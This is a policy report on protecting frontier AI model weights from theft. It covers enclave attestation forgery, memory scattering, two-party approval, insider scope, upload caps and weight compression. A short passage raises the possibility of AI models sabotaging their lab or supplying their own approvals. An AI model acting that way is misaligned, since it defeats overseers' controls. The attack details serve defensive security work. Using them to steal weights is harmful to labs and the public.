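TEE.fail matters most for the release of decryption keys, because an attacker can use the extracted Intel attestation keys to forge attestations. Those attestation keys came from fully updated machines that Intel's own system rated as trustworthy.

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with evidence from a different computer while running their own workloads unprotected. They didn't have to break the GPU, because GPU attestation relies on the processor's enclave as its anchor of trust (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*). They demonstrated this on a notebook-hosting tool and a chatbot's front end, not on a KMS that guards a frontier model. But a KMS that relied on the same evidence would presumably have sent its key to the attacker. Opening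 one server could then be enough to decrypt the weights on any machine the attacker chose.

The chipmakers replied that preventing physical attacks is not their responsibility. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as the affected platforms, and treats attacks of this kind as out of scope. AMD's bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation either. AMD takes the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* on a physical attack that the KU Leuven team reported.

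A quick repair may not be possible. Server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and both 2025 attacks exploit this. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated no update to the processor's built-in code can change how the memory is encrypted. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks but has been discontinued, partly for performance reasons. He considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

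AMD has been more forthcoming about other flaws. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a different attack that needs physical access, even though AMD considers that attack out of scope too. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released or planned mitigations for a routing flaw that appears to be the one behind Fabricked.

Leaving physical attacks out of scope is reasonable for a well-guarded cloud data center, though KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government surveillance program could get the necessary access. It is less reasonable for a customer's premises, because an intelligence agency could pose as a customer through a front company, and the $1,000 price of the equipment wouldn't deter it. Most customers, however, have little reason to risk a lawsuit by stealing a model, and the attacks still take skill.

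### Checking who holds the machine

Because the attacker needs physical access to the machine, it helps to know who has it. Ordinary attestation proves that a chip is genuine but doesn't identify the organization that manages it. In Sakurai's proposal, an organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. Before releasing a key, the KMS compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. An attacker who has opened a server at home fails this check even with a stolen attestation key, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to a chip the organization hasn't certified.

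The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. An organization can also withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. AMD and Intel have equivalents, but each works only on its maker's chips, and AMD's is intended for cloud providers.

This reduces the useful targets from every compatible server in the world to those on the list. It suits a lab that rents from a large cloud company and trusts that company's physical security. Sakurai explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach the listed machines. A certificate also doesn't help if the lab suspects the customer, because it only confirms that the customer has the machine.

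### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM, a program developed at Georgia Tech, is designed for a lab that runs its own serving software on a rented machine and trusts the operating system, the drivers and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines). The attacker is someone nearby, such as another tenant on the same network or a technician with a probe. They can copy raw memory but don't have the serving software's record of what is stored where.

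Serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so an attacker hardly needs a record of their locations to copy them. *CloakLM* scatters the weights across memory in random order, in 2-megabyte pages, and can reshuffle them later. It also fills idle capacity on the link to the GPU with dummy traffic, so that copying takes longer.

The Georgia Tech researchers tested CloakLM with three language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. From an ordinary memory dump, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. Those 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which have 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) possible orders, too many to try. Copying 48 gigabytes took 45 seconds without the dummy traffic and over 8 minutes with it.

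The researchers measured no slowdown in the running model, whereas they put the added delay from enclaves at roughly 10 to 20 percent. The main delay comes at startup, when the dummy traffic added 9.1 seconds for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest, or a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, or less if many GPUs loaded their shares in parallel. Each reshuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and performance stayed stable with one every 1,500 iterations.

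These results are weaker evidence of security than of speed. The weights are still unencrypted, and the simulated attacker reassembled them by trial and error. A more skilled attacker might work out from the numbers which pages belong together. The researchers concede that attackers may adapt, and they describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They also emulated the tapping of the GPU link instead of using real hardware, and in that test they protected only a small classifier.

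CloakLM offers no protection against an owner who administers the machine, because whoever controls the host operating system can look up where each page went. An enclave is designed to stop that attacker. If the two are combined, the shuffling might slow down someone who got past the enclave by probing the GPU's memory.

### Revoking the key of a running model

A lab that falls out with a customer or suspects theft can tell the KMS to stop releasing the key. This can prevent encrypted weights from being loaded later, but a model that is already loaded can keep running without the key, because serving software keeps the weights in GPU memory for as long as it runs.

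| Where the weights are | What happens when the lab revokes the key |
|---|---|
| Encrypted on the customer's disk | The machine can't load them, unless someone has kept the data key |
| Loaded in an intact enclave | The model keeps running until the software stops or the machine restarts |
| Copied out of the enclave unencrypted | Nothing |

The lab can't directly turn off a running model, because the infrastructure operator controls the power and the network. But it could write the guest image so that the software requests permission every hour and erases the weights if it receives no response. The customer couldn't remove that check without changing the image's measurements and losing access to the key at the next start. However, a network failure lasting more than an hour would also shut down an honest customer's model.

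An hourly check works only while the weights remain inside the enclave. If access is revoked, a customer who has already extracted the weights can delete the encrypted file, return the server and keep a copy of the model.

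## Staff access inside a lab: Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and RAND's Level 3 controls

A lab gives its own researchers access to the weights for their work, so they don't have to open a server or forge an attestation to get it. The lab can decide how many people get access, for how long, and who else has to approve it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) covers the measures the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stronger protections for more dangerous models. The relevant danger was that a model might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could provide such help, but it couldn't rule it out, so it adopted ASL-3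 as a precaution.

Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard for itself and separately from RAND's SL3, though the two are easy to confuse. ASL-3 requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and said that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

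### Getting a colleague's approval

The control that most affects staff is two-party authorization. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic presents two-party authorization mainly as a defense against compromised accounts, since an outsider who takes over one employee's login still needs someone else's approval.

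Requiring approval for temporary access does less against a dishonest employee. A researcher with a real project can give a true reason, and an honest colleague will approve it. The approver judges the request and doesn't watch what happens next, so the researcher can misuse the access until it expires.

Anthropic's second control, a limit on outgoing data, applies at that later stage. It slows the copying of weights enough that someone may notice the theft. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out undetected, and it thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The more immediate benefit was that setting limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

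Two employees who collude can defeat the approval rule, because one can make the request and the other can approve it. They still face the outbound limit unless one of them can change it or get an exemption. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work, so some exemptions evidently existed.

An engineer can also reach the weights without requesting access, by adding a few lines of code that make the serving software copy them elsewhere. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, cryptographic signatures that identify each change's author, and designated teams to own critical files. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. A lone engineer would have to hide the malicious lines from a reviewer, but a colluding reviewer would approve them. The signatures would help investigators afterwards, though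 the copy might already be outside the company.

Some of the other controls work better against outsiders than against employees. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on company devices, which stops much ordinary malware but not an employee who misuses an approved program. It also plants decoys to catch intruders. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network may well touch one, but an employee who takes only the files they use every day probably won't.

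### Which insiders the standard covers

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover state programs that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Whether it covers an employee depends on whether they count as a "basic" or "sophisticated" insider.

A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Despite the names, the distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the sales department who cannot get access to those systems is a basic insider.

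Among insiders, ASL-3 covers only basic ones. Anthropic therefore commits to stopping employees who would have to break in to reach the weights, but not those who already have access. Two-party authorization constrains employees with access, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it is enough to stop them.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the standard. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it meant that the standard no longer covered anyone with legitimate access to the systems that hold the weights.

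Anthropic leaves out targeted state programs because it expects testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That may be true of a government that already has weapons scientists, but it is a poor reason to leave out an employee, who could sell the weights to a group with no such scientists.

In its ASL-3 announcement, Anthropic named "more sophisticated insider threats" as one of the areas where it would keep improving.

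### The dispute over cloud staff

Later in 2025, critics asked how ASL-3 applied to people at the companies that host Anthropic's models. Amazon and Google run Claude in their own data centers, and both develop competing models. A senior executive at either company could, in principle, send a team to read the weights from the memory of a server running Claude.

The critics argued that ASL-3 covers this attack. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for those at its business partners. The critics said the exclusion for insiders didn't apply because the policy specified "internal employees," and an Amazon executive is not an employee of Anthropic. They said the exclusion for the ten or so best-resourced groups didn't apply either, because it concerns attackers who develop novel attacks using unknown software flaws, and someone who controls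 the building has easier options. They doubted that ordinary cloud data centers could withstand such an attack, and concluded that Anthropic was breaking its own policy.

An Anthropic employee, without claiming to settle the matter for the company, replied with a broader reading of "insider" as anyone with authorized access, including people at partner companies. In this reading, people authorized to access the weights were sophisticated insiders and out of scope. Partner staff who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights were in scope, and the employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against them.

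| Person | Critics' reading | Anthropic employee's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher who can request access to weights | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud technician who can reach the server but isn't authorized to access weights | Covered | Covered |
| Cloud employee authorized to access weights | Covered | Not covered |
| Cloud executive who orders a theft | Covered | Depends on the executive's authorization |

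The critics' reading of "insider" is better. The policy's footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", which few readers would take to include another company's executives. But the two sides agree about the technician, so much of the dispute is about whether the protection works, and reading the policy more closely can't settle that.

Defenders of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own operators cannot access customers' data, and that an outside security firm has reviewed the design. Anthropic also requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, audit logs, protections against insiders and approval for access to deployed models. These measures should stop a technician acting alone, but they are less reassuring against an executive who can give orders to the people who run them. Hardware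 protections can also fail once someone opens the machine, as cheap physical attacks published in 2025 showed. None of this shows that a cloud company has tried to steal Claude, and getting caught would be ruinous for a company that did.

### What changed in 2026, and what other labs have disclosed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the new version added a public roadmap with graded goals, some of them for security. It also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes with redactions every three to six months and outside experts review under certain conditions.

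Those reports are now the more useful guide to which insiders the company thinks it can stop. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, as Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. ASL-3 had excluded those insiders from its scope when it took effect more than a year earlier. Anthropic added that it was investing in stronger safeguards and did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

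A lab's AI models can also be insiders if they run code on machines that hold weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins its list of threats with sabotage by the company's own models. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry task force on SL5, urged labs to treat AI systems as a new kind of insider that may behave in ways no human insider has. Requiring a second approval helps only if the model can't also supply that approval.

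Less is public about OpenAI, and most of it comes from the press. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes a policy of "information tenting" that OpenAI began introducing in summer 2024. Staff on a secret project had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI applied the policy to the model it released as o1, then code-named Strawberry. It also moved much of its technology onto isolated systems and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* adds that OpenAI strengthened physical security at its data centers.

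Tenting mainly protects ideas by limiting who hears about new algorithms. OpenAI's rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval is more relevant to weights. It resembles Anthropic's outbound limit but restricts where data can go instead of how fast. A malicious employee would need to find an approved connection or get a new one approved, which a colluding approver could arrange. The press accounts describe what OpenAI was doing in 2025, which gives less assurance than a public commitment to keep doing it.

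The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend stronger security as models become more capable and use RAND's levels to describe it. Outsiders can learn from this what kind of attacker Google wants to stop, but not how many employees can read the weights or who has to approve their access.

### RAND's controls for Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, turns the earlier SL3 guidelines into something closer to a checklist. It proposes 262 security controls against organized cybercrime and insider threats, which address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalog that federal agencies use, and designed them so that a lab could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months.

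Anthropic draws on the same catalog, but its "more than 100" new controls can't be compared directly with RAND's 262, because the two organizations may count controls differently. The difference in scope is more informative. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a lab's own disgruntled employees, while ASL-3 doesn't cover threats from the employees with the best access. A lab could therefore satisfy ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

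The main ideas for controlling staff access go back to RAND's 2024 work. RAND urged labs to limit the number of copies of the weights, authorize fewer people to access them, harden the interfaces to the weights, and set up programs to detect insider threats. It found that none of its priority measures was widely in place but that all were feasible within a year.

*Fewer copies* is the most basic of these controls, because the others protect only the copies a lab knows about. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An employee with such a copy doesn't have to ask anyone for access, and limits on network traffic don't stop them from carrying the laptop out of the building.

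*Hardened interfaces* let staff use weights without being able to copy them. A researcher sends an experiment to the machine that holds the model and gets the results back, but has no command for downloading the weights. Whoever maintains the interface could add that command. Research on a model's internals also needs detailed results, in which someone could hide parts of the weights.

*Insider monitoring* looks for warning signs, such as an employee who suddenly reads far more than their work requires. It is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on keeping people out. But it works after the fact, so an alert can't recover a copy that has already been made.

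| Measure | What one malicious employee can still do | What a second one adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Misuse a remaining copy they work with | Approval for an extra copy |
| Fewer authorized staff | Steal, if they are among those who keep access | Approval for the first one's request |
| Hardened interfaces | Leak data through results, or weaken an interface they maintain | Approval for a change that allows downloads |
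| Insider monitoring | Copy before anyone reacts | Silence, if the second one handles the alerts |

Reducing the number of people with access helps more against pairs of thieves than against lone thieves. Suppose each of *n* people with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal the weights. This figure is made up, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it.

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

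chance of at least two = 1 − 0.999ⁿ − n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | At least one willing thief | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Cutting the access list from 200 people to 20 makes it about nine times less likely to include at least one thief and more than 90 times less likely to include at least two. Two-party authorization therefore protects the weights much better if the lab also keeps the list short.

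The last column probably overstates the danger from pairs who form by chance, because two willing thieves have to find each other, and asking the wrong colleague could end in an arrest. It understates the danger from an intelligence agency that recruits both, because the chances are then not independent and neither thief has to risk asking. The table also covers only cases where the second person is dishonest, but an honest approver who is busy or trusts a friend can be just as useful to a thief.

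### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The best-documented theft by an insider at a leading AI company did not involve model weights. Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account for about a year. According to US prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. During that time he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded.

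The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together to train models. In her talk, Thiergart put the total at over 500 documents. Google didn't discover the uploads until around the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after the first one. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

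Ding's method of pasting material into a note-taking app wouldn't work for weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to paste. A limit on outgoing data that would stop the theft of a terabyte file would not have stopped him from taking his PDFs, which were far smaller.

The case is still relevant to weights because the employee went unnoticed for a year and a half, much longer than it would take to steal weights. The employee had ordinary access and used ordinary software, and Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry.

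Prosecutors said that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building, making it look as though Ding was at work when he was in China. People often do small favors like this for colleagues, and an employee who approves access requests will sometimes be asked for one.

### The Financial Times assessment of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, a Financial Times report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to Daily Sabah. The rating came from two unnamed people, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, supported it on the record, saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta. newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the report, notes that the rating estimates how well the companies would resist an attack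 and doesn't mean anyone has stolen a model.

The rating is plausible. It agrees with Anthropic's admission in August and is close to Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. If both the rating and her estimate are right, the labs made little progress in a year and a half. But the two may be based on different methods, and attackers' abilities changed in the meantime.

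"Just below" is hard to interpret because neither Gupta nor Protothema, a Greek outlet that also covered the report, identifies the assessors or says which controls were missing. A lab could miss SL3 because of a late audit or because of an unmonitored copy of the weights on a research server, and only the unmonitored copy would help a thief much. RAND's detailed controls were also barely three months old. A lab that started on them the day they appeared, and took the six to 12 months that RAND allows, would finish between late February and late August 2027. Their recent publication is a weaker excuse for lacking the basic measures, which RAND said in May 2024 were feasible within a year.

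Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of supply chains and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models. She wants the government to help with classified threat assessments and security expertise. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies. According to Gupta, she told the Financial Times that they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

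Anthropic responded that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Gupta and Protothema report.

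## Isolated weight servers with a cap on outgoing data: the SL5 draft standard

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, sets out a design for the isolated systems and tighter staff access that Rosen asked for. It describes how a lab could keep its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Its publisher is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology. Contributors included senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the Task Force notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

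The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, whereas RAND designed its SL3 controls to be in place within a year. The Institute for Security and Technology says on its page about the Task Force that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches that level.

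### The attacker and the lab that the draft assumes

The Task Force assumes the attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that their government has built up over decades. They can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, break into buildings and pick up electromagnetic signals from the machines. A lab can't count on noticing an attacker like this, so some of its defenses have to work even when nobody notices the attack.

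The SL5 draft standard is mainly intended for a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. The Task Force expects such a lab to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That assumption makes the rest of the design workable, because a lab with no outside users for a model can disconnect it from the internet. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab selling access to a model would have to run it elsewhere, under weaker protection.

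The strictest rules apply to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds the lab itself sets. A lab under commercial pressure could therefore keep a profitable model outside the network by setting the threshold a little higher.

### A disconnected network with the weights isolated inside it

The SL5 network can span several sites, including an ordinary research office in San Francisco, as long as every site meets the same standard. Encrypted links join the sites, and each link passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

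Every machine on the network, and every desk where someone can use it, must be in a "Red Zone". Red Zones are shielded rooms modeled on those where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

Inside this network are the *Weight Enclaves*. Each is a group of machines in one building, isolated from the rest of the network except for a narrow, controlled link. The name does not refer to a single chip's protected memory. Only machines that need direct access to a covered model's weights belong inside, and less dangerous models stay outside.

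A Weight Enclave may run only software that has been tested and cryptographically signed, and the AI chips themselves must block unsigned code. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results immediately. These rules prevent an engineer from adding code that copies the weights elsewhere, unless the people who test and sign the code miss it or are helping with the theft.

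Signing each program separately isn't quite enough, because an attacker who controls the host machine might run approved operations in an unintended order and leak data that no single operation would. The Task Force calls this a composition attack. It suggests having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole.

These rules would slow research down. People who study a model's internals often choose each experiment based on the last result, and every new program would have to wait for testing and a signature. The draft allows much faster work in the wider network, where AI models can write experiments and run them on confined machines with few privileges. Researchers could presumably develop a method there on a weaker model, then submit the finished program for use on the covered one.

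### Query access for most researchers, weights for a few custodians

Most researchers would have inference-only access, as customers do, but would query the model from a shielded room. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on weights, recommended a similar division in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). He proposed limits on data transfer, vetted query interfaces, and isolated networks for the people who need the most flexible access.

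The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. A separate document defines the levels in detail, but the draft gives the main obligations.

| Level | What the employee agrees to | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring | Background disclosure form, with a new check every 18 months |
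| SenL-2 | The same | Background disclosure form |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Background disclosure form |
| SenL-4 | Reporting travel; two-person approval for sensitive actions | The form, plus interviews with the employee and references |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company | The same as SenL-4, with a new check every 13 months |

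Two people must approve any operation on the weights. At least one must be a SenL-5 custodian, but the other can have passed less thorough checks. The Task Force suggests enforcing this rule with split keys or approval software. Split keys are safer. The federal catalog that the draft builds on recommends rotating the pairs, so that two people don't work together long enough to trust each other enough to collude.

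One of the physical rules could undermine the idea of having only a few custodians. Everyone except SenL-5 staff needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time they are in a Red Zone, and every desk on the network is in a Red Zone, including the desks of researchers who only send queries. If one custodian can escort ten researchers in a shared room, a lab with 500 researchers would need 50 custodians on duty to let them work. The lab would have to make far more people custodians than the weights require, or accept escorts who are too busy to watch anyone closely. Labs will probably ask for a sensible exception for rooms that contain only query terminals.

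The architecture gives an attacker very different results depending on which component they compromise.

| Compromised component | What the attacker gets | What else must fail |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's account | Answers from the model | The boundary of the Weight Enclave, and a way off the disconnected network |
| A server in a Weight Enclave | Readable weights, with only a slow way to send them out | The cap, or the lab's ability to notice in time; and a way off the network |
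| One custodian | One of the two approvals | The second approver |
| A custodian and a second approver | Possibly a full copy on a portable drive | Checks on what leaves the building |

### Why a cap still works when nobody notices the theft

A cap on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, notes that most secrets, such as emails or source code, are too small to protect this way. Weights are so large that a limit might allow a lab's normal work but prevent the theft of a model, even if the attacker controls every server inside. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a policy institute that consulted 21 security experts, adds that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

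Under the draft, hardware at the boundary of the Weight Enclave limits the rate of outgoing data. An attacker who takes over the servers can't raise the limit with a software command. The hardware also doesn't have to detect stolen data, because it only restricts volume. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* similarly distinguishes limits that measure only the amount and rate of traffic from network taps that read its contents. Disguising the weights as harmless data might evade a tap, but the cap would still apply.

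Two formulas show how a cap and monitoring work together. They simplify a model by Davis Brown and colleagues in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*:

time in days = file size ÷ usable outbound data per day

chance of staying undetected = (1 − p)^days

Here *p* is the chance that the lab notices the theft on any given day. "Usable" data is the part of the outgoing traffic that the attacker can fill with stolen weights. Suppose that this is 10 gigabytes (GB) a day, which is a little under 1 megabit per second, and that *p* is 1 percent. For a model with one trillion parameters, the results are:

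| Bits per parameter | File size | Days needed | Chance of staying undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 200 | 13% |
| 8 | 1 TB | 100 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 50 | 61% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | about 14 | 87% |

The 10 GB and the 1 percent are examples. The Task Force hasn't proposed a figure for the cap and lists the choice among its open questions. Brown and colleagues assume a daily detection chance of 0.1 percent, reasoning that attackers would adjust their activity to stay hidden. At that rate, a thief would have an 82 percent chance of taking the full 2 TB undetected.

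However, the number of days doesn't depend on *p*. Even if the lab's monitoring never detects the thief, copying out the 2 TB file still takes 200 days. During that time the lab may find the intrusion by luck, rebuild the servers for some other reason or replace the model. Without a cap, a thief with a fast connection could finish in hours.

Halving the cap doubles the number of days a theft takes, which squares the thief's chance of staying undetected. For the 2 TB file, that chance falls from 13 percent to 1.8 percent.

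The formulas treat detection as equally likely every day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who sends more data might be easier to spot. The lab's chances of noticing could also fall over time, if an intruder who has gone undetected for the first month has learned how the monitoring works.

The cap also limits the lab's own work. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes, produces about 17 MB of text a day, so a total limit of 10 GB a day leaves room for about 580 agents working around the clock. A lab that has automated its research might want many thousands. The Task Force suggests removing the model's written-out reasoning before the answers cross the boundary, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. If nine tenths of the text is reasoning, removing it makes room for about 5,800 agents.

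### How much smaller a thief can make the file

The figure of 1.15 bits per parameter comes from an experiment by Brown and colleagues, published in January 2026. Companies that compress models usually want the smaller version to run quickly. A thief can compress a model much more heavily by accepting a version that doesn't work well at first and repairing it with further training after the theft.

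The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an openly available model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of a percent of the text used for its original training. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. Random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same retraining, about what guessing would achieve, so nearly all of the model's knowledge must have survived the compression.

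This is strong evidence for one small model and one test. The compressed version was noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text (a loss of 3.69 compared with 3.28, where lower is better). A thief who wanted the model for difficult research might care more about that damage than about a quiz score. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, though Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold.

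A larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 percent to 65.5 percent at about 3 bits per parameter and to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, so more retraining might have repaired the loss.

The paper also claims, on much weaker evidence, that attackers could achieve up to 100-fold compression. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that the weights stayed close to the originals down to about 0.1 bits per parameter. But they lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed model, so the work doesn't show whether it could still answer questions. The same measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would be a problem for frontier labs if actual tests confirmed it.

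Brown and colleagues also note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size, so a thief gains less from further compression. For a model that already runs at 4 bits per parameter, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks the file about 3.5 times, and the theft in the example takes 14 days instead of 50. That is still a large difference, but much smaller than 16-fold.

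A cautious lab should plan for the 144 GB file anyway, because it is close to the 200 GB that RAND's advice implies for a model of this size. For 144 GB to take a year to steal, the lab would have to cut the usable data to about 0.4 GB a day. If all outgoing data were capped at that rate, the lab could run only about 23 of the agents in the earlier example, or 230 without their reasoning.

The signed-code rule may help more here than a tighter cap. Compressing a trillion parameters takes a lot of computation, and the attacker has to do it before sending the file, on Weight Enclave machines that run only approved programs. Brown and colleagues leave this computation out of their model but say a defender might detect it. An attacker who can't run a compression program has to send the weights at whatever precision the lab uses.

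Brown and colleagues also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. The compressed file grew by only 3 to 10 percent, which would add about a day at most in the 14-day example. They had better results with forensic watermarks, hidden marks that can help trace a stolen copy but don't prevent the theft.

### Where the cap fails

The Task Force states that the draft's cap assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, a lab needs other controls.

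Roy Rinberg, Annabelle Michael Carrell and colleagues explain in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a company running a public service can't set its limit on outgoing data below what it has to send its customers. They roughly estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. If all of that went through one boundary, a thief who could use the whole limit would need two days to steal a 2 TB file. In practice, a company spreads the traffic over many data centers, each of which could have a lower limit, and it can compress the text before sending it.

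Images, audio and video make the problem far worse. Brown and colleagues estimated how much outgoing data a thief might be able to use on a service with 100 million daily users. Their hypothetical model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB in total. The table uses the top of their range and assumes the weights are not compressed.

| What the service sends | Usable data per day | Time to copy 3.6 TB |
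|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | about 16 years |
| Text and images | 31 GB | about 4 months |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days |
| Text, images, voice and video | 23 TB | under 4 hours |

Those are order-of-magnitude guesses, but the range is so wide that the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. A cap can protect a model that sends out text, but it gives almost no protection to one that streams video. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound. The servers with the most valuable weights would then send out only text, so their cap could stay low.

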